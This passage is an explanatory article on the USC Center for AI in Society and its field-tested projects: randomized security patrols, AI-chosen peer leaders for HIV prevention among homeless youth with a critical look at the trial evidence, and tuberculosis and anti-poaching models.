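# Field-tested, partner-driven AI for social impact: the approach of the USC Center for AI in Society

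## The center and the approach it set out in 2016

The USC Center for AI in Society (CAIS) is a joint research center of the Viterbi School of Engineering and the Suzanne Dworak-Peck School of Social Work at the University of Southern California in Los Angeles. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist, and Eric Rice, a social work researcher, launched it in September 2016 to apply artificial intelligence to problems such as homelessness, the spread of HIV, suicide and wildlife poaching. Its researchers design and test systems together with partner nonprofits, public agencies and service providers. Until recently it was called the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, and its website still had that name at the top in mid-2026. It has no connection with the Center for AI Safety, which has the same initials.

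This kind of work is called AI for social impact. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which Tambe co-wrote, defines it as research that treats measurable benefit to society as a main goal and serves people or causes that lack the resources to commission such research themselves.

The center began with seven scholars, four from engineering and three from social work. Its first money came from the two schools and the provost's office, with government grants to follow, according to Tillmann in *AI For A Better Tomorrow*. Tambe had left the directorship by September 2020, when the computer scientist Bistra Dilkina joined Rice as co-director (Ballon, 2020, *Bistra Dilkina Named CAIS Co-Director*). Neither founder directs the center today. *USC Researchers Presented Ways to use AI for Social Good at ShowCAIS* (Tang, 2026) names three directors: Dilkina, the engineer and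 computer scientist Phebe Vayanos, and John Blosnich of the social work school, who is serving as interim, according to a USC Today *Q&A* with him (2026). The center's current mission is to advance AI "for the well-being of vulnerable communities" through partnerships with community groups and policy makers (USC CAIS, *Mission*).

### The method, and what it departs from

The 2016 announcements mainly promised work on problems ranging from climate change to security, with little detail about how a project would run. The closest thing to a method was advice from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, a guest at the launch event. According to the social work school's *Betting on Artificial Intelligence to Help Humanity*, he warned computer scientists and social workers against acting as consultants to one another, and told the computer scientists to go to places like Venice Beach and learn how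 young people there experience homelessness.

The center later described its approach in its *Vision Statement* of August 2019, which it revised in August 2021 by changing only the center's name. Researchers first embed themselves in the setting of the problem. They then define the research agenda with partner organizations, looking for places where a computational tool could do something new or multiply the effect of existing work. The tool should extend what staff can do: "We do not replace humans; we enhance their capacities." The researchers test the tool where people would use it, then revise and retest it until it is useful.

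The statement does not define "useful". The manager of a homeless shelter might call a tool useful if it saved her staff an hour a day, while an epidemiologist would want fewer infections. The statement also has no rule for who decides when the loop may stop, so each project has had to settle both matters itself.

Even so, this approach differs markedly from most AI research. Usually a researcher proposes a method, runs it on a benchmark (a fixed dataset with a known right answer for each item) and publishes if the score beats earlier ones. This is cheap and quick, and it lets laboratories compare results. Perrault and colleagues accept it as a way of expanding knowledge, but argue that any social benefit often comes many years later, once somebody has turned the method into a usable tool.

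A model that scores well on a dataset can still fail to produce good outcomes for several reasons. The data may be inaccurate. Park rangers record only the snares they find, so a patch of forest with no recorded snares may have none, or the rangers may have missed them. A model could therefore predict the records well but predict poaching poorly. The people who have to act on the model's output may also have other duties, be delayed, or doubt the advice. Finally, people adapt. Travelers who work out where ticket inspectors stand will change their habits, and a fixed dataset doesn't capture that change.

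The measure used to judge an algorithm may be a step or two removed from the outcome people care about. In January 2015 USC (2015) announced that an algorithm for HIV prevention among homeless youth, later the center's founding project, increased the spread of information by about 60 percent. At that point the algorithm had run only in computer simulations, so it had not yet informed any young people or prevented any infections.

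Perrault and colleagues conclude that only a field test can confirm that a project has met its goal, because any model simplifies reality. They are right that a field test is necessary, but it can measure the wrong thing, as one of Tambe's own early projects shows.

### Tambe's patrol schedules

Tambe came to the center with almost a decade of experience deploying algorithms outside the university. His group's first deployed system, ARMOR, went into use at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes how it randomized checkpoints on the roads into the airport and canine patrol routes inside the terminals. Related systems followed for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, and for Coast Guard patrols in several American ports.

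All of them are based on a game theory model called a Stackelberg security game. A defender has too few patrols to cover every target. An attacker watches the patrols, learns how often they cover each target, and strikes where he expects to gain most. If the defender covers target *i* with probability *c*, her expected payoff from an attack there is *c* times her payoff when the target is covered, plus (1 − *c*) times her payoff when it is not. The program looks for the probabilities that give her the highest expected payoff once the attacker has chosen his target.

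A small example shows why a patrol should choose its post at random but with unequal odds. Suppose one patrol guards two terminals, an attack on the first would do 2 units of damage and an attack on the second 1, and an attack on a guarded terminal does none. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and does 1 unit of damage. If the patrol tosses a coin, the attacker goes to the first, where the expected damage is 2 × ½, or 1 unit. If the patrol guards the first terminal two-thirds of the time, the expected damage is ⅔ of a unit at either terminal, and any other split would let the attacker do more on average.

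Attacks on airports are so rare that no one can know whether ARMOR prevented any. Perrault and colleagues report that the airport police seized more firearms and drugs after its introduction and went on using it for ten years. This is encouraging, but the rise in seizures is measured only against the earlier period, with no comparison group.

Trains offered better conditions for a test, because people dodge fares every day and inspectors can count them. The Los Angeles Metro, with some 300,000 daily riders, had no ticket gates at the time and relied on sheriff's officers to check tickets in stations and on board. Tambe's group wrote a program that gave each team of officers a randomized timetable showing which stations to check and for how long, which trains to board, and where to get off. Perrault and colleagues concede that fare evasion has limited social importance, but they valued it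 as a testbed.

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that interruptions disrupted the patrol schedule in four of the first five trials. An officer would stop to write a citation, make an arrest or deal with an emergency, and miss the next train. The rest of the schedule then referred to trains she was not on. It contained no instructions for how to resume it, and officers often abandoned it.

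In simulations, a small chance of delays that any officer could have predicted made the patrol schedule nearly useless. With no delays, about 11 percent of simulated riders on one line found it worthwhile to skip the $1.50 fare. With a 5 percent chance of delay, that share rose to 74 percent if officers abandoned the schedule at the first interruption, and to 44 percent if they continued with arbitrary checks.

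The group therefore rebuilt the model using a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when actions may not go as intended. The new model worked out what a team should do next from every place and time it might be in, rather than producing a single list of steps. The officers carried the result on a smartphone, and after a delay they could request a new list of steps starting from where they were. In simulation, the same 5 percent chance of delay now barely changed the rate of evasion.

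The field test took place on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Teams of two officers followed either the new game-theoretic schedules or schedules that picked each action at random, and they weren't told which. With either kind, they could depart from the schedule on the phone and go somewhere they thought more promising. The department would not let the researchers try the old fixed timetables again because it considered a failure on duty unacceptable.

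| | Game-theoretic schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Days of patrol | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes of patrol | 855 | 765 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Fare evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Days on which officers overruled the schedule | 0 | 8 |

The officers caught about 60 percent more evaders with the game-theoretic schedules, a statistically significant difference, and never felt the need to overrule them. After delays, they also made 18 uses of the update function that the group had added in response to the failed trials.

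The fifth row of the table, which follows from the two above it, shows that officers found evaders at nearly the same rate under both kinds of schedule. The gain came from checking more passengers, because the new schedules sent officers to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded spots might have done as well or better in the short run, and that they had no time to try it. They expect such postings to fail later, once riders learn to avoid them. But 21 days of short patrols gave riders little chance to learn, so the test could not show whether fewer people were dodging fares, which was the purpose of the patrols.

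The project was good preparation for the center's method. Researchers worked with the tool's intended users, including John P. Sullivan of the sheriff's department, who co-wrote the paper. They watched the tool fail, found out why, and built something better. One large difference from the later work was that the partner was a law enforcement agency with money and authority, and the model represented other people as opponents to be caught.

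### Rice's drop-in centers

Rice's experience was with people institutions often fail to reach. His interest grew out of volunteering at a drop-in center in Hollywood, according to the school's *Finding Solutions on the Streets*. A drop-in center is a place where homeless young people can get food, clothing, health services and help from a case manager without living there. One such center, My Friend's Place, began in 1988 with two men handing out bagged meals from their cars, and it now serves more than 1,150 young people a year, according to its *About Us* page.

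Rice had worked with My Friend's Place since 2003. From 2007 to 2012 he led a project on HIV prevention through the social networks of homeless youth. The National Institute of Mental Health funded it with about $681,000, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Rice, 2020). By the time he met Tambe, he had years of interviews and maps of who knew whom. He also had the staff's trust, which an engineering department could not have earned quickly. Two more drop-in centers, Safe Place for Youth in Venice and the Los Angeles LGBT Center's Youth Center on Highland, later joined the founding project as partners. Staff from all three organizations also co-authored a study of such centers that Rice, Thompson and colleagues (2021) presented at a social work conference.

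Rice wanted the new center to be an equal partnership between two academic disciplines, computer science and social work. In an account of a seminar by USC CAIS, he said that it should be "more than just computer scientists working with community organizations," and also more than social work researchers using ready-made machine learning tools. The vision statement is vaguer about the role of community organizations. It describes them as collaborators who help define the agenda, with no stated share in the money or the final decisions.

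The problem that brought the founders together concerned peer leaders, young people trained in HIV prevention who pass what they learn to friends and acquaintances. When USC Today interviewed Jacob Buhl, one of the peer leaders, he was 25 and had been homeless since his teens. He told his friends about Safe Place for Youth and the free HIV tests, dental care and legal help they could get there. According to USC CAIS's account of the project, Rice reasoned that homeless youth already tell each other where to find a free meal or a safe place to sleep, and that health information could spread the same way.

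A drop-in center can train only a few peer leaders at a time, so the choice of leaders matters. Laskow (2015) wrote in *Can an Algorithm Help Prevent HIV From Spreading Among Homeless Young People?* that programs often choose whoever is keen or whoever the staff believe to be popular. Rice had run such a program himself and thought he would have gotten further if he had chosen people more cleverly. Friendships among the young people were also hard to determine, because someone might come one day and then stay away for a month, or fall out with the friend who had brought him.

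Tambe heard Rice speak about this and recognized a problem similar to his own. He had been working on how to allocate a limited "hearts-and-minds" effort in Afghanistan, which also meant choosing a few people to talk to and hoping their influence would spread. Data from Afghanistan were scarce, but Rice had a detailed census of homeless youth in Los Angeles.

Heather Carmichael, the executive director of My Friend's Place, saw a problem that neither founder's training covered. Her clients had little reason to trust adults or systems, and her staff were deliberately open with them about what they were doing and why. She told Laskow that staff would need a young person's consent and could hardly start the conversation with "our computer has chosen you." She still wanted to try it because her clients' risk of HIV was so high, provided it did them little or no harm.

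## The HIV prevention project with homeless youth, 2015 to 2021

Choosing peer leaders is an influence maximization problem, which means picking a few people in a social network so that information spreads from them to as many others as possible. A drop-in center can train at most *k* leaders, and each informed person then tells each friend with probability *p*. The best set of leaders is the one with the highest expected number of informed people.

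Degree centrality, the standard method, picks the people with the most friends. This can waste training places, because popular people often have the same friends. Suppose eight young people use a center that can train two of them, and *p* is 0.5. A and B each know C, D and E, while F knows G and H. If A and B, the most popular, become leaders, C misses the message only if neither of them tells him, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. After one round of telling, C, D and E therefore each have a 75 percent chance of knowing, and the expected number of informed people, counting the leaders, is 2 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25. F has fewer friends than B but shares none with A, so if A and F become leaders instead, five people each have a 50 percent chance of knowing, and the expected number is 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5.

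With eight people, this takes a minute by hand, but a network of 150 has about 14 billion possible sets of six leaders. Nobody knows *p*, and the map of friendships is incomplete. Training only a few leaders at a time does let staff use what they learn at one session to choose whom to invite to the next.

### HEALER, DOSIM and the first pilot tests

Yadav's dissertation proposal, *Influence Maximization for Social Good* (2019), reports that PSINET, the algorithm the group presented in 2015, could handle a network of realistic size but broke down as the number of leaders per training rose. Its successor, HEALER, uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a variant of the train patrols' planning method for situations that are partly hidden. HEALER cannot observe who has already heard the message, so it keeps a running estimate, and it adds any new friendships the leaders mention at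 each training. The full problem is far too large to solve, so the program splits the network into parts, solves simplified versions of each and combines the answers.

HEALER needs a single value for *p*. Staff at the centers guessed about 0.5, and the researchers chose 0.6. DOSIM, the next algorithm, uses a range instead, here 0.4 to 0.8. It treats the choice of leaders as a game against an opponent who sets the probabilities as unfavorably as possible, and searches for a plan that does nearly as well as the best one, whatever the true probabilities are within that range.

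The first tests with young people began in spring 2016 and ran for seven months at two drop-in centers in Los Angeles. *Influence Maximization in the Field*, a 2017 conference paper by Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, describes three pilots with 173 participants. Each pilot used one method of choosing leaders and a separate group of youth. Staff held three trainings of about four leaders each. A month after the last training, the researchers asked the other participants whether anyone in the study had talked to them about HIV prevention.

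| | HEALER | DOSIM | Degree centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth recruited | 62 | 56 | 55 |
| Share who answered the follow-up survey | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Share of non-leaders who had heard about HIV prevention from a peer | about 70% | about 70% | about 27% |
| Share who began HIV testing, among informed non-leaders with no recent test | 37% | 25% | 0% |

The 2017 paper reports that the algorithms had a 184 percent advantage in spreading information. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization*, a 2018 summary of the same pilots by Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, reports about 160 percent, which is the percentage increase from 27 to 70. Both estimates compare the share of non-leaders who remembered a conversation.

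The testing figures are based on very few people. About 36 members of the degree centrality group answered the follow-up survey. Even if none of them were leaders, 27 percent of 36 is about ten, and the 0 percent in the table covers only those of the ten who had no recent HIV test. A wider count shows a smaller contrast. *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) compared the HEALER and degree centrality groups after three months. It reported that HIV testing increased by 18.8 and 8.1 percent respectively, and condom use during anal sex by 12.1 and 3.3 percent.

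Degree centrality plausibly did worse for the reason given in the eight-person example. In its pilot, 21 percent of all friendships linked one leader to another, so they could not spread information to anyone new. The share was 8 percent with HEALER and 4 percent with DOSIM. HEALER also picked leaders from every cluster of friends at each training, while degree centrality missed about half of the clusters on average.

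But each method was tested on a different group of young people, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Reusing one group would have been hard because its members would already have heard the message. To check, Yadav and colleagues simulated all three methods on the degree centrality group's network, and both algorithms still outperformed degree centrality. For HEALER and degree centrality, the simulated spread was within about 10 percentage points of the spread in the field. DOSIM reached 70 percent of non-leaders in the field but only about 40 percent in simulation, and the researchers concluded that something outside their model had helped it.

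### What went wrong, and how CHANGE dealt with it

The researchers had first used a Facebook application to map friendships from the young people's online contacts, then added what they and the staff saw at the centers. Facebook was a poor guide to these friendships because many homeless youth had little access to it, and their online contacts were often not the people they spent time with.

Some invited youth also missed the trainings because they were in jail, had found a place to stay, or had no money for the bus. With HEALER, the researchers marked the absent person as unavailable and ran the program again, while DOSIM supplied a list of substitutes in advance.

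The third obstacle was the labor and computing power required. Mapping a whole network meant interviewing more than a hundred young people, which took a dedicated team days, and DOSIM needed hours or days on a high-performance computing cluster. No drop-in center could do this alone. *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, a 2018 conference paper by Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, presented CHANGE as an algorithm that a center could run on a laptop in minutes.

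To use CHANGE, staff interview only about a fifth of the youth. They pick a person at random, ask who his friends are, then pick one of those friends at random and ask her the same question. They repeat this until they reach their interview limit. The friend tends to be better connected than the first person, because people with many friends are named more often, a pattern known as the friendship paradox. In the eight-person example, the average person has 2 friends, while a random friend of a random person has 2.25 on average. In the group that later tested CHANGE, the figures were 2.98 and 4.04.

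Wilder and colleagues first tested the interviews with 72 youth. At the center, staff could find only 53 percent of the friends the youth named, which ruled out an earlier method that followed a chain from friend to friend. But they could find one friend for at least 80 percent of the youth who had named any. The answers were also incomplete. The youth reported 51 friendships, the researchers observed 23 and the staff listed 46, with little overlap. In simulation, though, leaders chosen from the self-reports alone achieved at least 87 percent of the spread possible if all the friendships were known.

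Because *p* is unknown, CHANGE tries ten values between 0 and 1. It makes a plan for each value, calculates how well that plan would do if any of the other values were the true one, and keeps the plan whose worst result is closest to the best achievable. On two earlier networks of homeless youth, it kept the plan for *p* = 0.2. Across the values the paper reports, from 0.01 to 0.8, that plan reached at least 88.7 percent of the best achievable result.

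CHANGE then adds leaders one at a time, each time choosing the person who most increases the expected number of informed people. In the example, A comes first, with an expected 2.5 people including herself. F would then add 2, but B would add only 1.75, because A may already have told B's friends. The program sets each invited person's chance of attending at 50 percent. After each training, staff enter who came, and the program uses this record to choose the next group. Wilder and colleagues proved that this step-by-step method always achieves at least 39 percent of the spread of the best possible plan, provided the network and *p* are known. It usually does much better. In simulations on three real networks, CHANGE achieved 70 to 88 percent of the spread that the same method achieved with a complete map of the network.

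CHANGE's pilot had 64 participants. The researchers gave CHANGE data on the friendships of only 12 of them and trained ten leaders. A month after the study began, 80 percent of the non-leaders they could find had heard about HIV prevention from a peer. However, they found only 34 participants, and Wilder and colleagues did not claim that CHANGE had beaten the earlier algorithms. It seemed to do about as well as they did with far less interviewing.

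### The trial with 713 young people

The pilots had mostly measured conversations about HIV prevention. The larger study that followed was designed to test whether the program changed behavior. Between September 2016 and October 2018, the team recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 at My Friend's Place, Safe Place for Youth and the Youth Center on Highland. The study had three arms. In one, CHANGE chose the peer leaders (253 participants), and in another, the researchers chose them by degree centrality (209). The control group (251) had no peer leaders but received the centers' usual services, which included free condoms and weekly on-site HIV testing. Each center hosted each arm once, for nine deployments in total, with at least six months between arms so that new clients could replace the old ones.

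In both peer leader arms, the team trained 20 percent of the youth as peer leaders. Social workers and social work students taught them a half-day course on sexual health, HIV prevention, communication, leadership and self-care, then held seven weekly half-hour check-ins. Leaders received $60 for the course and $20 for each check-in, and most commonly attended four check-ins. The team surveyed all participants at the start and tried to survey them again after one month and three months.

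| Answers at the start, one month and three months | CHANGE | Degree centrality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condomless anal sex in the past month | 27%, 18%, 18% | 33%, 35%, 24% | 22%, 21%, 24% |
| Condomless vaginal sex in the past month | 36%, 30%, 20% | 42%, 43%, 32% | 46%, 35%, 40% |
| HIV test in the past six months | 74%, 82%, 75% | 67%, 80%, 74% | 72%, 81%, 83% |
| Average score on a quiz about HIV | 58%, 69%, 65% | 56%, 64%, 63% | 57%, 63%, 59% |

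These are raw figures for the people who answered each survey. For the main analysis, the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the groups, such as housing and sexual orientation, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 young people in 100 report condomless anal sex, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If two groups both start at 0.25 and the control group stays there, an odds ratio of 0.69 means that the other group's odds fall to 0.69 × 0.25, or about 0.17, which is roughly 15 young people in 100.

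Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, found an odds ratio of 0.69 for condomless anal sex in the CHANGE group relative to the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98). The ratio for the degree centrality group was 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17). An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, so only the CHANGE result is statistically significant, and only narrowly. For condomless vaginal sex, the CHANGE ratio was 0.78 (0.57 to 1.05), which was just short of significance. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth*, called the trial the first empirical validation, to their knowledge, of AI methods for optimizing health programs that work through social networks.

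HIV testing, which had looked promising in the pilots, rose in all three arms, and neither way of choosing leaders led to a larger increase than in the control group. The ratio for CHANGE was 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12); a ratio above 1 would have favored CHANGE. Rice and colleagues suggest that asking young people about HIV tests may prompt them to get one when testing is available on site. The leaders themselves, however, became more likely to get tested.

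Scores on the HIV quiz improved in both peer leader arms relative to the control group, but mainly among the leaders. This fits poorly with the theory behind the project, because the algorithm is meant to spread information, and the young people who were supposed to receive it learned little that the quiz measured. Perhaps their friends persuaded them to use condoms without teaching them any facts. The training covered how to talk to friends as well as what to tell them, but the trial offers no direct evidence for this explanation.

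### How strong the evidence is

A medical journal published a fuller account, *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021), which gives the odds ratio for condomless anal sex as 0.67 (0.46 to 0.95) instead of 0.69. The small difference comes from a version of the model that separates changes among the leaders from changes among everyone else. The effect remains after this separation, so it was probably not confined to the leaders. The abstract overstates the result by giving the probability of seeing such an effect by chance as below 0.001, while the results section gives 0.03.

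Both 0.69 and 0.67 compare CHANGE with having no peer leaders, not with degree centrality. Only one of the two methods differs significantly from the control group, but that doesn't prove that they differ from each other, and 0.80 lies well inside CHANGE's interval. In the raw figures, condomless anal sex fell by between 9 and 10 percentage points over three months in both arms.

The journal article does compare the two groups directly. From the start to the one-month survey, condomless anal sex fell more in the CHANGE group than in the degree centrality group, with an odds ratio of 0.43 (0.19 to 0.97). Rice and colleagues argue that this faster change matters because many young people leave a center within three months. That is a good argument for CHANGE if the difference is real, but the comparison was post hoc, not part of the main analysis, and the upper end of its interval is close to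 1.

It also depends on a group that answered a different question. Most participants reported whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex with each recent partner. The first 54 members of the degree centrality arm, about a quarter of it, instead reported how often they had used condoms over the past month, and the researchers counted anyone who answered "most of the time" or less as having had condomless sex. This may partly explain the arm's high initial rate of condomless sex. The preliminary report notes the difference, but the journal article describes only the later wording.

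Those 54 young people were at Safe Place for Youth, where the degree centrality pilot had recruited 55 in the same year. The trial's CHANGE group at My Friend's Place had 64 members, the same number as the CHANGE pilot. The team probably counted at least some pilot participants again in the trial. If so, the pilots and the trial are not independent evidence.

The trial was a quasi-experiment, meaning it compared groups that received different treatments without randomly assigning individuals to them. Rice and colleagues argue that randomly assigning individuals was impossible because the leaders' messages would have spread to friends in the other arms. They are right, but the team could have randomized the order in which each center hosted the three arms, although with only nine deployments the arms might still have been unbalanced by chance.

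The small number of deployments also affects the confidence intervals. The model accounts for repeated surveys from the same person and for differences between drop-in centers, but neither report describes adjusting for friends in the same group influencing one another, which the program was designed to encourage. If friends change together, 253 participants provide less information than 253 strangers would, and the true intervals are wider than the published ones. The main result's interval has an upper limit of 0.98, so a slightly wider one could include 1, which would be consistent with no effect.

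Many participants also missed the follow-up surveys. About 66 percent answered at one month and 58 percent at three months, with the heaviest losses in the degree centrality arm. Those who missed both surveys tended to know less about HIV and to use the drop-in centers less. If they also took more risks, their absence would make any group appear to take fewer risks over time. Rice and colleagues reply that drop-in clients are much harder to trace than youth in shelters or recent runaways, and that another study of a similar population lost about as many participants.

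The trial relied entirely on participants' self-reports. In the preliminary report, Rice and colleagues expected any tendency to hide risky behavior to be about equal in all arms, but conceded that they could not guarantee this without random assignment. Young people whose friends have been urging them to use condoms may feel more pressure to report that they did. This could make both peer leader arms look better than they were compared with the control group, but would not obviously favor CHANGE over degree centrality.

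One theoretical result casts doubt on whether choosing leaders carefully is worth the effort. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) showed that in several standard models of large networks, slightly more people picked at random can spread information as widely as the best possible smaller group. In the eight-person example, two random leaders inform 3.6 people on average, compared with 4.5 for A and F, but three random leaders inform 4.9. The example exaggerates the effect because a third leader is a big addition in a group of eight and counts as informed herself.

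The theorem may apply poorly to a drop-in center, which has perhaps a hundred clients and little time before they move on. In practice, a center has to decide whether it is cheaper to interview a dozen young people and run CHANGE or to train a few more leaders. In the trial, each extra leader cost up to $200 in payments, plus staff time. The trial can't show which option is cheaper, because no arm used randomly chosen leaders.

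## From field experience to published principles, 2018 to 2022

The HIV trial recruited its last participants in October 2018. Tambe and Rice's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Work* (2018), an edited book whose first half describes the HIV project, appeared a month later. Most of the second half is by AI and social work students who worked together at the center on projects such as a chatbot for questions about sexual health. The chapter on the pilots, subtitled "The Arduous Journey from Emerging to Deployed Application," ends with lessons learned. The first lesson in a dissertation on the same project, *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019), is that researchers must run pilots in the real world, because people's health is at stake and the models of how information spreads are complex.

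Those lessons came from a single project. In December 2019, around the time Tambe left USC for Harvard, Perrault and colleagues posted an article that drew on twelve years of work, beginning with the patrols at Los Angeles airport.

### The definition and the four stages

They define AI for social impact as work that brings measurable benefit, focuses on groups that cannot commission research themselves, and takes up areas that have gained little from AI so far, usually because neither companies nor governments had a direct interest in paying for it.

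Much of the article's material falls outside this definition, because the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard all belong to governments with a strong interest in security. Perrault and colleagues say they include the airport project for completeness, since it inspired the rest.

They call their method the data-to-deployment pipeline. It has four stages:

1. Immersion. Researchers gather the existing data, travel to the site and talk to the people involved. They want to know who makes the decisions, what those people know, what they can do, and what each action costs.
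2. Predictive model. Researchers estimate what the data do not show directly, often by sorting cases into high and low risk.
3. Prescriptive algorithm. A program works out how to use limited staff or money, given those estimates.
4. Field test and deployment. Researchers return to the site, compare the new system with the existing approach, and go back to the design if it falls short.

In a May 2021 talk, transcribed in ADM+S's *AI for Social Good* (2021), Tambe explained why prediction alone is not enough. It would be enough if a nonprofit could help everyone at high risk, but staff with a list of 100,000 people at risk still have to decide whom to call this week.

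The scheme fits the HIV project loosely. The project had no past data on how often young people pass on a message, so the researchers used interviews and guesses instead of a predictive model.

The article also describes field tests less precisely than the studies it cites. It reports that the train patrols beat "the status quo", although the sheriff's department had refused to let the researchers test its old timetables. It also reports that 30 to 40 percent of "the community" began HIV testing in the HEALER pilot, but the figure covered only non-leaders who had been informed and had not been tested recently.

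### Six lessons and where they came from

Perrault and colleagues close with six lessons. Researchers should choose projects that can lead to real use in the near future, go into the field, expect data to be scarce, find partners in other disciplines and consider fairness. Conferences should judge this research differently from other AI work.

The emphasis on fieldwork, revision and expert advice predates the center. Most of what the group later wrote about collecting data and earning trust came from its work at the drop-in centers.

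| Principle | Experience behind it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ask experts for what the data cannot show | Attacks on airports are too rare to learn from, so safety experts estimated the harm an attack on each terminal would do | 2007 |
| Go into the field, then revise | Officers on the trains missed connections and abandoned their schedules | By 2013 |
| Run small pilots first | Facebook was a poor guide to friendships, and invited youth missed the trainings | 2016 |
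| Make data collection part of the technical problem | Mapping the friendships at one drop-in center took a team days | 2016 to 2018 |
| Keep the system simple to operate | Staff often could not find the next person an algorithm wanted to question | By early 2018 |
| Explain what the data are for | Youth spoke more freely about their friends once they knew how a program would use the answers | 2016 to 2018 |

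No such event prompted the attention to fairness. Perrault and colleagues write that fairness had been part of their partner organizations' ethos, and that explicit questions about it were only beginning to arise. In his 2021 talk, Tambe said that information had reached racial groups about equally in the networks his team studied, but that it could spread very unequally in others. He added that nobody yet knew how to prevent this when most of the network is unknown.

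### Scarce data and operational simplicity

Tambe had dealt with scarce data before, in airport security. The problem at the drop-in centers was different. The young people knew who their friends were, but it was hard to collect that information from them.

The article offers four strategies. Researchers can build data collection into the plan for deployment, which may also energize the partner's staff. They can treat the choice of what to collect as part of the technical problem, as CHANGE does when it selects a fifth of the youth to interview, though the data must then be worth more than they cost. They can pick methods that suit small datasets, and Perrault and colleagues concede that older statistical techniques may beat recent machine learning on these. When data are too rare, expensive or sensitive to collect, researchers can rely on expert judgment or on experiments with human subjects.

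The 2020 trial paper by Wilder and colleagues closes with five lessons: listen to experts in the problem first, expect data to be the bottleneck, value simplicity, run small pilots, and build trust with the community. By simplicity they mean what they call operational simplicity. An algorithm can have any amount of internal complexity, as long as its interactions with the outside world are few and can withstand mishaps.

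They learned this by giving up ARISEN, an algorithm for which they had proved a performance guarantee. ARISEN, which has its own chapter in Tambe and Rice's book, starts from young people picked at random and moves from friend to friend to estimate the size of each one's cluster. It then chooses peer leaders from the largest clusters. In networks made up of such clusters, it is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible spread while questioning only a small share of the people.

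Each answer determines whom to question next, so the process stops if staff cannot find that person. With CHANGE, by contrast, staff lose only one interview if they cannot find a friend. The tradeoff is that parts of CHANGE have no theoretical guarantee, according to *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018).

Tambe leaves this episode out of his talks. In his 2021 talk and September 2022 slides, he explains the interviewing step with the cluster method, and the slides add its theorem. He then describes the trial without mentioning that the team had replaced the method before the trial paper's final version of CHANGE. A listener could easily conclude that the trial, with 713 young people, tested the method that the theorem covers.

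### Accurate predictions and good decisions

A more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. Tambe, Dilkina and their colleagues examined this problem using records of tuberculosis treatment in Mumbai, where patients take pills for six months. In a program called 99DOTS, opening each dose reveals a hidden phone number, and a free call to it counts as proof that the patient took the dose. Health workers visit some of the patients who stop calling, but one worker may be responsible for more than a hundred patients.

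In *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019) used the records of about 17,000 patients from February 2017 to September 2018. They first show how an accurate model could do harm. Suppose a patient misses a week of pills, a health worker visits him, and he takes every pill the following week. Workers rarely recorded their visits, so the data show only a bad week followed by a good one. A model trained on these data would correctly predict the good week, and a worker who relied on that prediction would skip the visit that led to it.

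The researchers therefore trained their model on periods when a home visit was unlikely. At the same rate of false alarms, it identified 248 patients who were about to start missing most of their doses, compared with 204 for the existing method of counting recent missed calls.

Killian and colleagues next applied the model to a planning problem. A health worker has 100 patients in several places and can visit one place a day for a week. A visit succeeds if she reaches a patient on or before the first day he would have missed a dose. They trained one version of the model to predict missed doses as accurately as possible and another to produce the best schedule of visits. The version trained for scheduling predicted missed doses less accurately, and by a standard measure it did worse than counting last week's missed doses. Yet it yielded about 15 percent more successful visits.

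For example, suppose the worker can visit one of four places, where she would reach 1, 1, 1 and 4 patients in time. If a model predicts 1, 1, 2 and 1, its errors total 4 patients, and she goes to the third place, where she reaches one. With predictions of 3, 3, 3 and 4, the errors total 6, but she goes to the fourth place and reaches four. Similarly, the Mumbai model's predictions were worse overall but better for the places with the most patients to reach.

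The 15 percent gain comes entirely from past data. No health worker followed either schedule, and the model was not in use when the study came out. A visit counted as successful if it would have come in time, whether or not the patient would then have taken his pills. Some supposedly missed doses had been taken without a call, since nearly 15 percent of patients with a recorded outcome seldom called and still finished treatment successfully. Perrault and colleagues write that the method can "further improve outcomes" and do not mention that the visits were hypothetical. The study did not measure anyone's health, but it is good evidence that a model should be judged by the decisions it leads to.

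The wildlife project did test its predictions in the field. Its system, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), divides a park into one-kilometer squares and uses past patrols, animal density and terrain to estimate where rangers will find signs of poaching. Rangers miss many snares, which made prediction difficult for early versions. A later version trained separate models for different amounts of patrolling, because a record of no poaching is more reliable where rangers have patrolled more.

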